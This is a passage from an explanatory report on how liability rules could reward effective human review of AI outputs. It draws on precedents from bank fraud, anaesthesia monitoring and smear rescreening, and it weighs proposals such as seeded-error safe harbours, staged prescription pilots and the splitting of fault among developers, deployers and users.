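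But losses to these scams rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from the trade body UK Finance, which counts a scam when a firm closes the claim and includes payments abroad, so some of the increase may reflect older scams or scams shifting to payments abroad. Criminals may also have adapted. About 69% of cases start on online platforms, which pay nothing under the rule. Banks can't take down the advertisements that lead to these payments, though they can interrupt the payments themselves.

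### What closed claims taught anaesthetists

Anaesthetists and their hospitals had long been liable for negligence. The rule did not change in the 1980s, but the cost of that liability had grown. Anaesthetists made up about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of malpractice payouts, because a patient who goes without oxygen for a few minutes can die or suffer permanent brain damage.

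The Harvard hospitals shared an insurer, so a committee of their anaesthetists could study the claims together. The claims repeatedly involved breathing failures that had gone unnoticed. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards, which required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the following year.

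The society also began collecting closed claims from across the country. These were malpractice cases that insurers had settled or otherwise finished. Robert Caplan and colleagues analysed 1,541 of them in 1990. Breathing problems accounted for 34%, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. Reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the breathing-related injuries, compared with 11% of the other injuries.

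Telling anaesthetists to be more careful would not have been enough, because a conscientious one could carry out the standard check and still miss a misplaced breathing tube. The usual check was to listen to the patient's chest. Among cases where the tube had gone into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe and the records showed that someone had listened, the sounds had wrongly reassured them in 48%. That is not the method's general failure rate, since patients whose anaesthetist caught the mistake in time seldom sue.

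Two instruments could detect what people missed. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures exhaled carbon dioxide, which is absent if the tube is in the wrong place. The society began requiring oximeters in 1990 and a carbon dioxide test of the tube's position in 1991.

Closed claims are useful for suggesting causes but are a poor measure of risk, because they leave out injured patients who never sued and the millions of operations that went well. Hindsight also affects reviewers' judgments. In another experiment, Caplan and colleagues gave anaesthetists descriptions of identical care with different outcomes, and the anaesthetists judged the care more harshly when the patient suffered permanent harm. Some of the 72% may therefore have been harder to prevent than they seemed afterwards.

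It is also not certain that monitoring made anaesthesia safer. John Eichhorn, who led the Harvard committee, counted 10 major accidents in about 757,000 anaesthetics given to relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals before the standards, and 1 in about 244,000 afterwards. The old rate would have produced about three accidents in the second period, so a count of one could easily be luck. A Danish randomised trial of about 20,000 patients in the early 1990s found that oximeters made staff 19 times as likely to notice low oxygen, but did not significantly reduce deaths or serious complications. Deaths from anaesthesia are so rare that a trial of that size could not have ruled out a worthwhile benefit.

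A 2006 analysis by Frederick Cheney and colleagues, covering several thousand claims, may be the most informative study. The share of claims involving death or brain damage fell steadily between 1975 and 2000, but the decline began before the new monitors arrived and did not seem to follow their spread. After the monitors arrived, breathing failures made up a smaller share of the remaining severe injuries. This fits the idea that the monitors caught the errors they were designed to catch, while better drugs, training and equipment reduced harm more generally.

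Liability deserves some of the credit, because it gave insurers a reason to keep detailed files and the profession a reason to study them. But engineers had developed the instruments for other reasons, and without them the same lawsuits might have led to little more than longer records. Anaesthetists had also been studying their own near misses since the 1970s, and a 1982 television documentary frightened the public about anaesthetic deaths.

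### Rescreening one smear in ten

A cervical smear test depends on a laboratory worker finding a few abnormal cells among tens of thousands on a slide. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories paid these workers by the slide and rushed them through far too many. Some women had received negative results even though their slides showed signs of cancer.

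Congress responded in 1988 with a law on laboratory standards. Under its regulations, a screener may examine no more than 100 slides a day, and the laboratory must have a qualified person rescreen at least 10% of each screener's negative cases before reporting them. The sample must include both randomly chosen and high-risk patients. Laboratories were already liable for negligent misreadings, and the regulations added a duty to do a set amount of checking, whether or not it found errors. In 1995, prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a laboratory with reckless homicide over misreadings after two women died.

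Random rescreening of one slide in ten can find at most about a tenth of the missed abnormalities. The following figures are invented to compare it with two alternatives that take the same total time. Suppose a laboratory has read 100,000 slides as negative, 500 of them wrongly. A full rescreen takes five minutes per slide and finds 80% of the errors on the slides it covers. A rapid review takes 30 seconds per slide and finds 40%.

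| Method (about 833 hours each) | Slides reviewed | Wrong slides among them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rescreen of a random 10% | 10,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Full rescreen of a targeted 10% that contains 40% of the errors | 10,000 | 200 | 160 |
| Rapid review of every negative slide | 100,000 | 500 | 200 |

Random rescreening would be the better choice only if rapid review missed more than 92% of the errors. Marc Arbyn and Ulrich Schenck pooled the published study results in 2000 and also concluded that rapid review of all negative slides was more effective than full rescreening of a random tenth. British laboratories had already adopted rapid review in the 1990s.

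Software can also choose which slides people recheck. In 1995 the Food and Drug Administration approved two systems, AutoPap and Papnet, to pick out negative smears or cells for another look. Papnet used a neural network, so AI-assisted targeting of human review is more than 30 years old.

A random sample, unlike a targeted one, can estimate how often a screener makes mistakes. But 10% of one person's work is a small sample for such rare errors. If a screener passes 10,000 slides a year as negative and 50 are wrong, the rescreen will find about four. It will find about eight for a colleague who makes twice as many mistakes, and chance could easily hide that difference in a single year.

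The same regulations also require a better-targeted check. When a laboratory finds a serious abnormality in a woman's slide, it must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years. This comes too late to prevent the original error, but it covers a small group of slides where mistakes are much more likely. Cervical cancer deaths were already falling because of screening, so it is hard to tell whether any of these rules saved lives.

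### Which conditions carry over to AI?

Shifting the cost of errors seems to work best when the errors come to light, the party that pays controls the process, and there is a workable way to detect them. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Did errors come to light? | Did the payer control the process? | Was there a workable method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cash machines | Yes, because each dispute could cost a refund | Yes | Cameras and better procedures |
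| British cash machines | Poorly, because banks dismissed complaints | No, the customer paid | Yes, but banks had little reason to use it |
| American shops | Yes, through disputed payments | Only the card reader | Chips for counterfeits, but not for stolen cards |
| British payment scams | Mostly, within months | The payment, but not the advertisement or call | Risk scores, delays and conversations |
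| Anaesthesia | Yes, once insurers pooled claims | Largely | Oximeters and capnographs |
| Cervical smears | Often years later | Yes | Rapid or targeted review, but the law required only limited targeting |

The first condition carries over to only some uses of AI. People quickly notice when their post disappears by mistake or their account is empty. They learn more slowly of a cancer missed on a mammogram, as with a misread smear, and a borrower whom a bank wrongly refused may never find out. Pooling claims could help, as it did for anaesthetists, and AI systems can store every output, which gives investigators more evidence than a handwritten chart does. But malpractice claims often take years to close. An anaesthetist in 1990 could still learn from an accident in 1983, whereas a developer may have replaced an AI model several times in that time.

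Whether the liable party can prevent errors depends partly on who is held liable. A hospital or bank controls how its staff review an AI system's output, while the developer controls the model. Britain's equal split of fraud losses between sending and receiving firms is an encouraging precedent for making both the developer and the hospital or bank pay, because each firm had its own means of stopping the fraud. In the economic models of AI advice, however, sharing liability can weaken the user's reason to check. A radiologist who bears the loss alone is more like the British cash-machine customer, who could take some care but had no control over the system.

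The third condition is the hardest to meet. Chips, oximeters and capnographs detected things that a shop assistant or doctor could not perceive, however motivated they were. Someone who reviews an AI system's work often looks at the same scan or file that the system used, as a second screener looks at the same smear. Extra liability can then increase checking without necessarily increasing detection. It is more likely to help where a reviewer can obtain independent evidence. For example, a bank employee can phone a customer about a suspicious payment and find out who asked for the money, which is information the software doesn't have.

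AI errors may be easier to reduce than fraud in one respect. Criminals look for the card, country or payment system with the weakest checks, so some of the fraud that one rule prevents will reappear elsewhere. But when one hospital improves its checks for tumours that software tends to miss, other hospitals do not miss more tumours as a result. Displacement is a bigger concern when people deliberately try to fool an AI system, for instance by testing which forged documents a bank's software will accept.

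## How could liability rules reward review that works?

Under Britain's scam rule, a bank that fails to stop a scam cannot reduce its share of the refund by showing that an employee looked at the transfer. A liability rule for AI could likewise make an organisation pay for errors regardless of how it reviewed the AI's output. Or the rule could reduce the payment, but only if the organisation can show that its reviewers catch errors. Current proposals also differ over whether the organisation, the manufacturer or an insurer should pay.

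### Charging the organisation that designs the review

*Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) examines what an organisation owes to outsiders when an employee wrongly accepts or rejects an AI system's output. It starts from German law, where an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employer also breached a duty of its own, but the civil code presumes that breach. This rule is weaker than full enterprise liability, but it lets a court consider whether a hospital arranged the review badly, as well as whether the radiologist misread the scan.

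The organisation has to take measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". A measure is possible if current scientific and technical knowledge offers one that works in practice, so Mayrhofer wants judges to use evidence from experiments on human reviewers. Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues found that physicians made the right diagnosis about 77% of the time without AI, but only 55% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson asked people to pick the item that was the same length as another. Without advice, people were right 98% of the time, yet they followed wrong AI advice in about 27% of tasks. They followed it less often if a second AI system gave the right answer, or if they believed the task was important.

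Mayrhofer uses such results to list possible measures. Organisations can have reviewers write down their own view first, give them advice from several systems, train them, and tell them how well the AI performs.

Mayrhofer uses the Hand formula to decide which measures are reasonable. If the reviewer and the AI judge a case the same way, closer scrutiny prevents little harm, so skipping it is not careless. The stakes also matter, since a mistranslated drug label can do far more harm than a mistranslated Christmas card.

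Under this approach, a signature might no longer protect a firm from liability. In the earlier example, a court that followed Mayrhofer would ask why the firm had not chosen targeted review.

Judges may get the science wrong, however. Jussupow's physicians seemed to resist wrong advice better if they had already made their own assessment, but the heart-sound experiment found no such benefit. If courts required reviewers to make their own assessment first, hospitals would pay for it whether or not it helped. Mayrhofer accepts that judges find it hard to use knowledge from other fields and that some measures can backfire. For example, experience with a good system may make reviewers complacent, while seeing it fail may make them distrust it too much. An organisation could reduce much of this uncertainty by testing its own reviewers, which would give the court better evidence than an experiment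 on other people doing another task.

The patient also needs access to that evidence. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have helped little, because its preamble suggested that it did not cover harm from a human decision based on AI advice. The drafters assumed that such harm is easy to trace to a person. Mayrhofer replies that the harm can usually be traced, but that it is hard to show that the person or the organisation was careless.

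### Making the manufacturer pay when everyone was careful

Economists have proposed a rule called manufacturer residual liability for robots that people operate or supervise. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the product had no defect. The rule therefore covers a well-made system that fails in a situation its designers did not foresee.

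In the economists' model, harm falls in inverse proportion to the manufacturer's research spending. If $10 million of research leaves $10 million of expected harm, the total cost is $20 million. Spending $20 million would halve the harm to $5 million, and spending $5 million would double it to $20 million, for a total of $25 million either way. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining harm will choose $10 million, which is also best for society. Buyers don't have to judge the product's safety, because a manufacturer with a dangerous product has to charge more to cover its liability. Careful operators might use the system too much, since they expect to pay for none of the harm, but the manufacturer can correct this by charging for each use.

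The value of review to a hospital would depend on what counts as care. If a signature were enough, the hospital would have the same reason to buy signatures as it has under ordinary negligence law. But the manufacturer would have to pay whenever a signature protected the hospital, so if a radiologist spent only two seconds on a scan, the manufacturer would want to prove it, and its software could record the time. A patient suing alone rarely has such good evidence.

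However, no country has tried this rule, and it would give the manufacturer an interest in proving reviewers careless, which it could do without improving review. It could cover the screen with warnings so that anyone who missed an error would look careless, as Citigroup's trader did. Courts could respond by treating a bad warning screen as the manufacturer's own fault. They would find it harder to recognise a careful reading that left no trace in the log, but the model assumes that they can.

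### Would protecting doctors make them careless?

In autumn 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) set out a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, its principle is that physicians, developers and healthcare organisations should each be accountable for their own part. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's legal losses, which moves liability back to the hospital or doctor regardless of how the law assigns it.

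The AMA's November call to protect physicians went further. Bettelheim reports that the AMA would send claims over properly used AI to the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly to a health system that required doctors to use the product. The AMA would also require AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

Making hospitals liable for the errors of systems they impose on their staff could move checks to better places. A hospital that had to pay for those errors would have more reason to test a system before buying it. It could also make sure that the software receives current laboratory results.

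Doctors would benefit from this proposal, and other groups also want the burden to fall elsewhere. State medical boards have stressed the physician's responsibility. According to Law360, Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that the boards' principles would make the physician solely liable, while Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The hospitals' and AdvaMed's positions concern monitoring, not compensation, but if doctors, hospitals and manufacturers all got what they wanted, few people would look for patterns in the errors.

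Doctors protected from liability might check less. In De Chiara and colleagues' model of hallucinations, users who do not pay for harm may stop checking altogether. Evidence from ordinary malpractice law is mixed. Frakes and Gruber found that immunity in military hospitals reduced spending without measurable harm. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after five states capped malpractice damages. But in 2016 Frakes and Anupam Jena found no fall in the quality of care after such caps, and some evidence that quality rose when the law held doctors to a higher standard. None of these malpractice studies involved AI, and a cap on damages gives doctors much less protection than the AMA wants.

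Much would depend on how the law defines proper use. If a product's instructions tell the doctor to verify every result, a doctor who misses an error may not have used it properly and would lose the protection. If proper use only means giving the product to the right kind of patient, the doctor could accept every recommendation unread and still be protected. A narrower law could protect doctors only from errors they could not realistically detect, but courts would need evidence of which errors those are.

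### A safe harbour for measured catch rates

A legislature could get that evidence by offering a safe harbour to organisations that test their reviewers. A hospital, bank or insurer would get legal protection if its reviewers caught a set share of the AI's errors. A seeded-error test, which places known errors among real cases, can estimate that share.

Airports have used such tests for decades. Software adds a fictional image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and the screener returns to examining the real bag. If the screener lets the bag through, the software shows what they missed. Supervisors can calculate how many fictional threats each screener catches, even though they don't know what is in the real bags.

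A hospital could do the same by adding an old mammogram that led to a confirmed cancer diagnosis to the day's scans, with a false "normal" result from the AI. An insurer could insert a request that independent experts had already found valid, with a recommendation to refuse it. The system would have to withdraw each case before anyone acted on it.

Suppose the law in the worked example halved payouts only for firms whose review caught at least 25% of all the AI's errors. Sign-off review catches 10%, so it would no longer qualify. It would cost the firm $100,000 and save it only $50,000. Targeted review catches 30%, so it would qualify, and its saving would rise from $150,000 to $325,000. The firm would then choose targeted review, which prevents more harm.

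This works only if the seeds enter the process before software chooses which cases a person sees. Otherwise the firm could give its reviewers a few easy cases and report a high catch rate, while most errors never reached a reviewer. The test must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seed.

The number of seeds determines how much the result means:

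| Seeds caught | Measured catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | about 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | about 71% to 87% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | about 74% to 85% |

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average would score at least 16 out of 20 about 5% of the time. If the organisation could repeat the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting such a score would rise to about 41%. The organisation should therefore have to report every attempt.

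More seeds give a more precise result but make the work less realistic. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see about 33 cancers that screening can find, at the rate in the German study. If the AI missed a tenth of those, or three or four a year, adding 100 seeds would make such cases about 30 times as common. People tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A short test full of errors could therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in ordinary work.

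Pooling results partly solves the problem. If ten radiologists each reviewed 20 seeds, the hospital would have a fairly precise overall rate, though not a reliable score for each radiologist. An overall rate suits a safe harbour for the organisation, which chooses the software and the workload.

The most serious weakness is that the seeded errors may not resemble the AI's real errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. A company that seeded only the first type could report a 75% catch rate while missing most errors of the second type. Organisations can take seeds from appeals, complaints and later diagnoses, but these leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered. A new version of the AI may also make different mistakes from the old one.

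Organisations would have good reason to make the tests easy, so someone else should choose the seeded errors and keep them secret. Secrecy can fail. In 2006 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that staff at San Francisco's airport had warned screeners about undercover tests. Outside tests can reveal problems that routine ones miss. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators hid some items on their bodies, so the result is weak evidence of how well screeners read X-rays, but it shows why a good score at one step should not protect the whole process from liability.

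A safe harbour that removed all liability would also leave some victims worse off, because a patient harmed by an error that good reviewers still miss would receive nothing. Legislators could avoid this by reducing only fines and punitive damages, leaving ordinary compensation intact. They would also have to decide whether bad test results can be used in court. A hospital that measures a catch rate of 40% has created evidence for the next plaintiff, which gives hospitals a reason not to test. Keeping early results out of court for a limited time would encourage testing but hide useful evidence from patients. Alternatively, the law could require the test, so that no organisation could protect itself by not testing.

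### Loosening review as evidence accumulates

Regulators can also start with sign-off review and relax it if the AI performs well. Utah is trying this with a system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot covers topical treatments, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

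*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review in Nolla's pilot. For the first 100 patients, a physician signs off on every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician audits a weekly sample.

Reaching 100 patients is weak evidence of safety. If the physician found no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only 60%, the true rate could be nearly 5%. A clean record over 500 patients is stronger evidence, since it would lower the limit to about 0.6% if the physician catches every error and 1% if the physician catches 60%. Seeded errors would therefore be useful in the first stage, when Utah needs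 to know how reliably the physician catches errors.

The weekly sample is meant to catch later deterioration, but a small one could miss it. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 would contain no errors about 36% of the time. Combining several weeks' samples would help, as would a rule that restores full review when errors pass a set limit, like the one in Vara's mammography software. Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes with skin creams do limited harm, but the same thresholds would be too loose for drugs that can kill.

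Liability could support these stages if it shifted to the company once nobody approves prescriptions in advance. The company would then pay for every harmful mistake, whether or not it was careless, so it would have a financial reason to stay at the earlier stage until it trusted its system. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, offers a precedent. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had malpractice insurance covering the AI itself.

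A company might respond by keeping a physician in the process indefinitely to take the blame. The law could prevent this by making the company liable at every stage. Paying for a physician's approval would then be worthwhile only if it prevented errors.

### Promises to pay when oversight fails

Companies could also commit themselves by contract, as in Bauer's model of a provider that promises to pay its clients if its human backup fails. A provider with good reviewers expects to pay less often, so it can afford a promise that a provider with token reviewers cannot. The promise can therefore give clients evidence of good review that training records do not.

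The payment has to be large enough to make up for failures that the client cannot prove. In symbols, the promised sum L must satisfy

L ≥ v / θ

where v is the client's loss and θ the chance of proving the failure. If the loss is $100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the promise must be at least $200,000. If the client checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model, the tool may share some of its errors. Should that reduce the chance of proof to 40%, the promise must rise to $250,000. The provider must also be able to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a sum larger than the loss. Bauer argues that English courts might enforce it if the client has a legitimate interest in keeping human backup available, but that American law offers no such opening.

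Insurance affects how much a provider can credibly promise. In January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI. Bauer's model suggests that if such exclusions last long enough, courts could stop enforcing the larger promises, and might not start again when insurance returned. This possibility is theoretical, because Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources instead of estimating it from data, and knows of no court that has yet recognised the legal interest the model relies on. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and has published a practitioner's book based on this work, and so has a business interest in the subject.

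Insurers could reward good review more directly by charging less to organisations that pass seeded-error tests. But an insurer that never inspects the reviewers can base its prices only on past claims, which leave out errors that nobody noticed or sued over. Contracts are also limited because the provider's client is often not the person harmed. If a provider broke a promise about its credit model, the bank using the model could collect compensation while an applicant the bank wrongly refused received nothing.

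### Would juries divide the blame as intended?

Any rule that splits liability has to work when jurors apply it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

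About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they often did not give it all to the company. Three people who had started with identical answers show the range:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One divided it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
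| One shifted blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least some of its share to the victim or user. That figure counts people like the second person in the table as misplacing blame, although dividing blame in proportion is a common legal method. The stricter measure counts only people like the third, and by that measure 27% of answers misplaced blame.

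This matters for reviewers because a doctor or loan officer is in much the same position as the user. If jurors moved the AI's share of the blame to a doctor who pays separately from the hospital, the hospital would have less reason to improve the process. Making the hospital pay its employees' share too avoids this. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, where the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, so the employer was responsible for 64%.

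The total mattered because Pennsylvania has what Nguyen and colleagues call a liability cliff. A defendant with at least 60% of the fault may have to pay the whole award, including the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Other states have cliffs for victims. Under a 50% bar, a victim who loses $100,000 can recover $51,000 if they bear 49% of the fault, but nothing if they bear 50%.

Jurors who knew about a cliff might adjust their findings to get the result they wanted. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned a rule with a cliff and saw how their percentages changed the payments. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 when the rules had no cliff. Overall, the cliffs raised the share of answers on the victim's side by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The few participants who crossed did not mention the money. One cut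 the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave almost the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich company. Joint liability would let the victim collect the full award from whichever can pay. The evidence is limited. Participants did not know whether anyone in the story was unable to pay, so they had little reason to manipulate the result. They also did not deliberate, and none of the cases involved a professional whose job was to check the AI. Joint liability also would not help a victim whom the jury wrongly blames.

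A 2026 Colorado law that replaces the state's AI Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies when someone sues for discrimination under state law over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault. A bank accused of using a discriminatory scoring system could argue that the developer hid a flaw, and the developer could reply that the bank never tested the system on its own applicants. Both would then have reason to keep test results. But each could also spend money gathering evidence against the other, and the law does not require either to measure how many errors the bank's reviewers catch.

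The reforms need different kinds of measurement, which affects how soon a legislature could introduce them:

| Proposal | Who pays | What must be measured | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability for badly designed review | The organisation using the AI | Whether a better checkpoint was available at reasonable cost | Courts require measures that do not work |
| Manufacturer residual liability | The manufacturer, if user and victim were careful | The user's care | Manufacturers collect evidence against users instead of helping them |
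| Protection for physicians | Manufacturers, and hospitals that require the product | Proper use, and which errors a doctor could detect | Doctors check less |
| Safe harbour for tested review | The organisation, with reduced liability if it passes | Catch rate and false overrides across the whole process | Easy or unrepresentative seeds |
| Review that loosens in stages | Ideally the company, at every stage | The AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate | Early results are too few or go out of date |
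| Insurance and contractual promises | The insurer or the provider | Provable failures, and ideally catch rates | Harmed outsiders receive nothing |
| Relative fault, as in Colorado | Developer and deployer, by share of fault | Each company's contribution to the harm | Companies spend money on shifting blame |
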